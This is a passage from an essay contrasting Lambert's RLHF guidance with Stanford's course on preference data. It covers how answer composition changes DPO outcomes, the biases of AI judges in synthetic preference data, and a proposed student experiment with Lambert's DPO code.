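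But this example also supports the practitioners, because A wins instead if C makes up less than 10% of the answers people compare. Both sides can therefore agree that data decides the result, but they disagree about how to tell whether data is good. Lambert mostly judges it by whether the trained model improves on tests. Stanford also asks whether the model's choices reflect the preferences of the people it serves, which they may not, even if the model does better on tests.

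The question of whose preferences count is harder to avoid when no person compares the answers. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on synthetic preference data, in which a strong AI model judges other models' answers. This is sensible advice for a first project because the method is cheap and works well. But judges such as GPT-4 favour long answers and answers that resemble their own, so a student who follows this advice may train a model to match the judge's biases without asking any users what they want.

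Lambert's home page and preface and Stanford's introduction give no evidence about what readers go on to build, so they can't show which approach trains better engineers. Students can test part of the disagreement with Lambert's DPO code. They could simulate annotators with the 55/45 rankings and train two models, one on data where C makes up 5% of the answers and one where it makes up 20%. In both datasets, A and B would split the remaining answers equally, and the two answers in each pair would be drawn independently. With enough data, the first model should favour A and the second B, although the loss and the annotators' preferences are the same in both runs.
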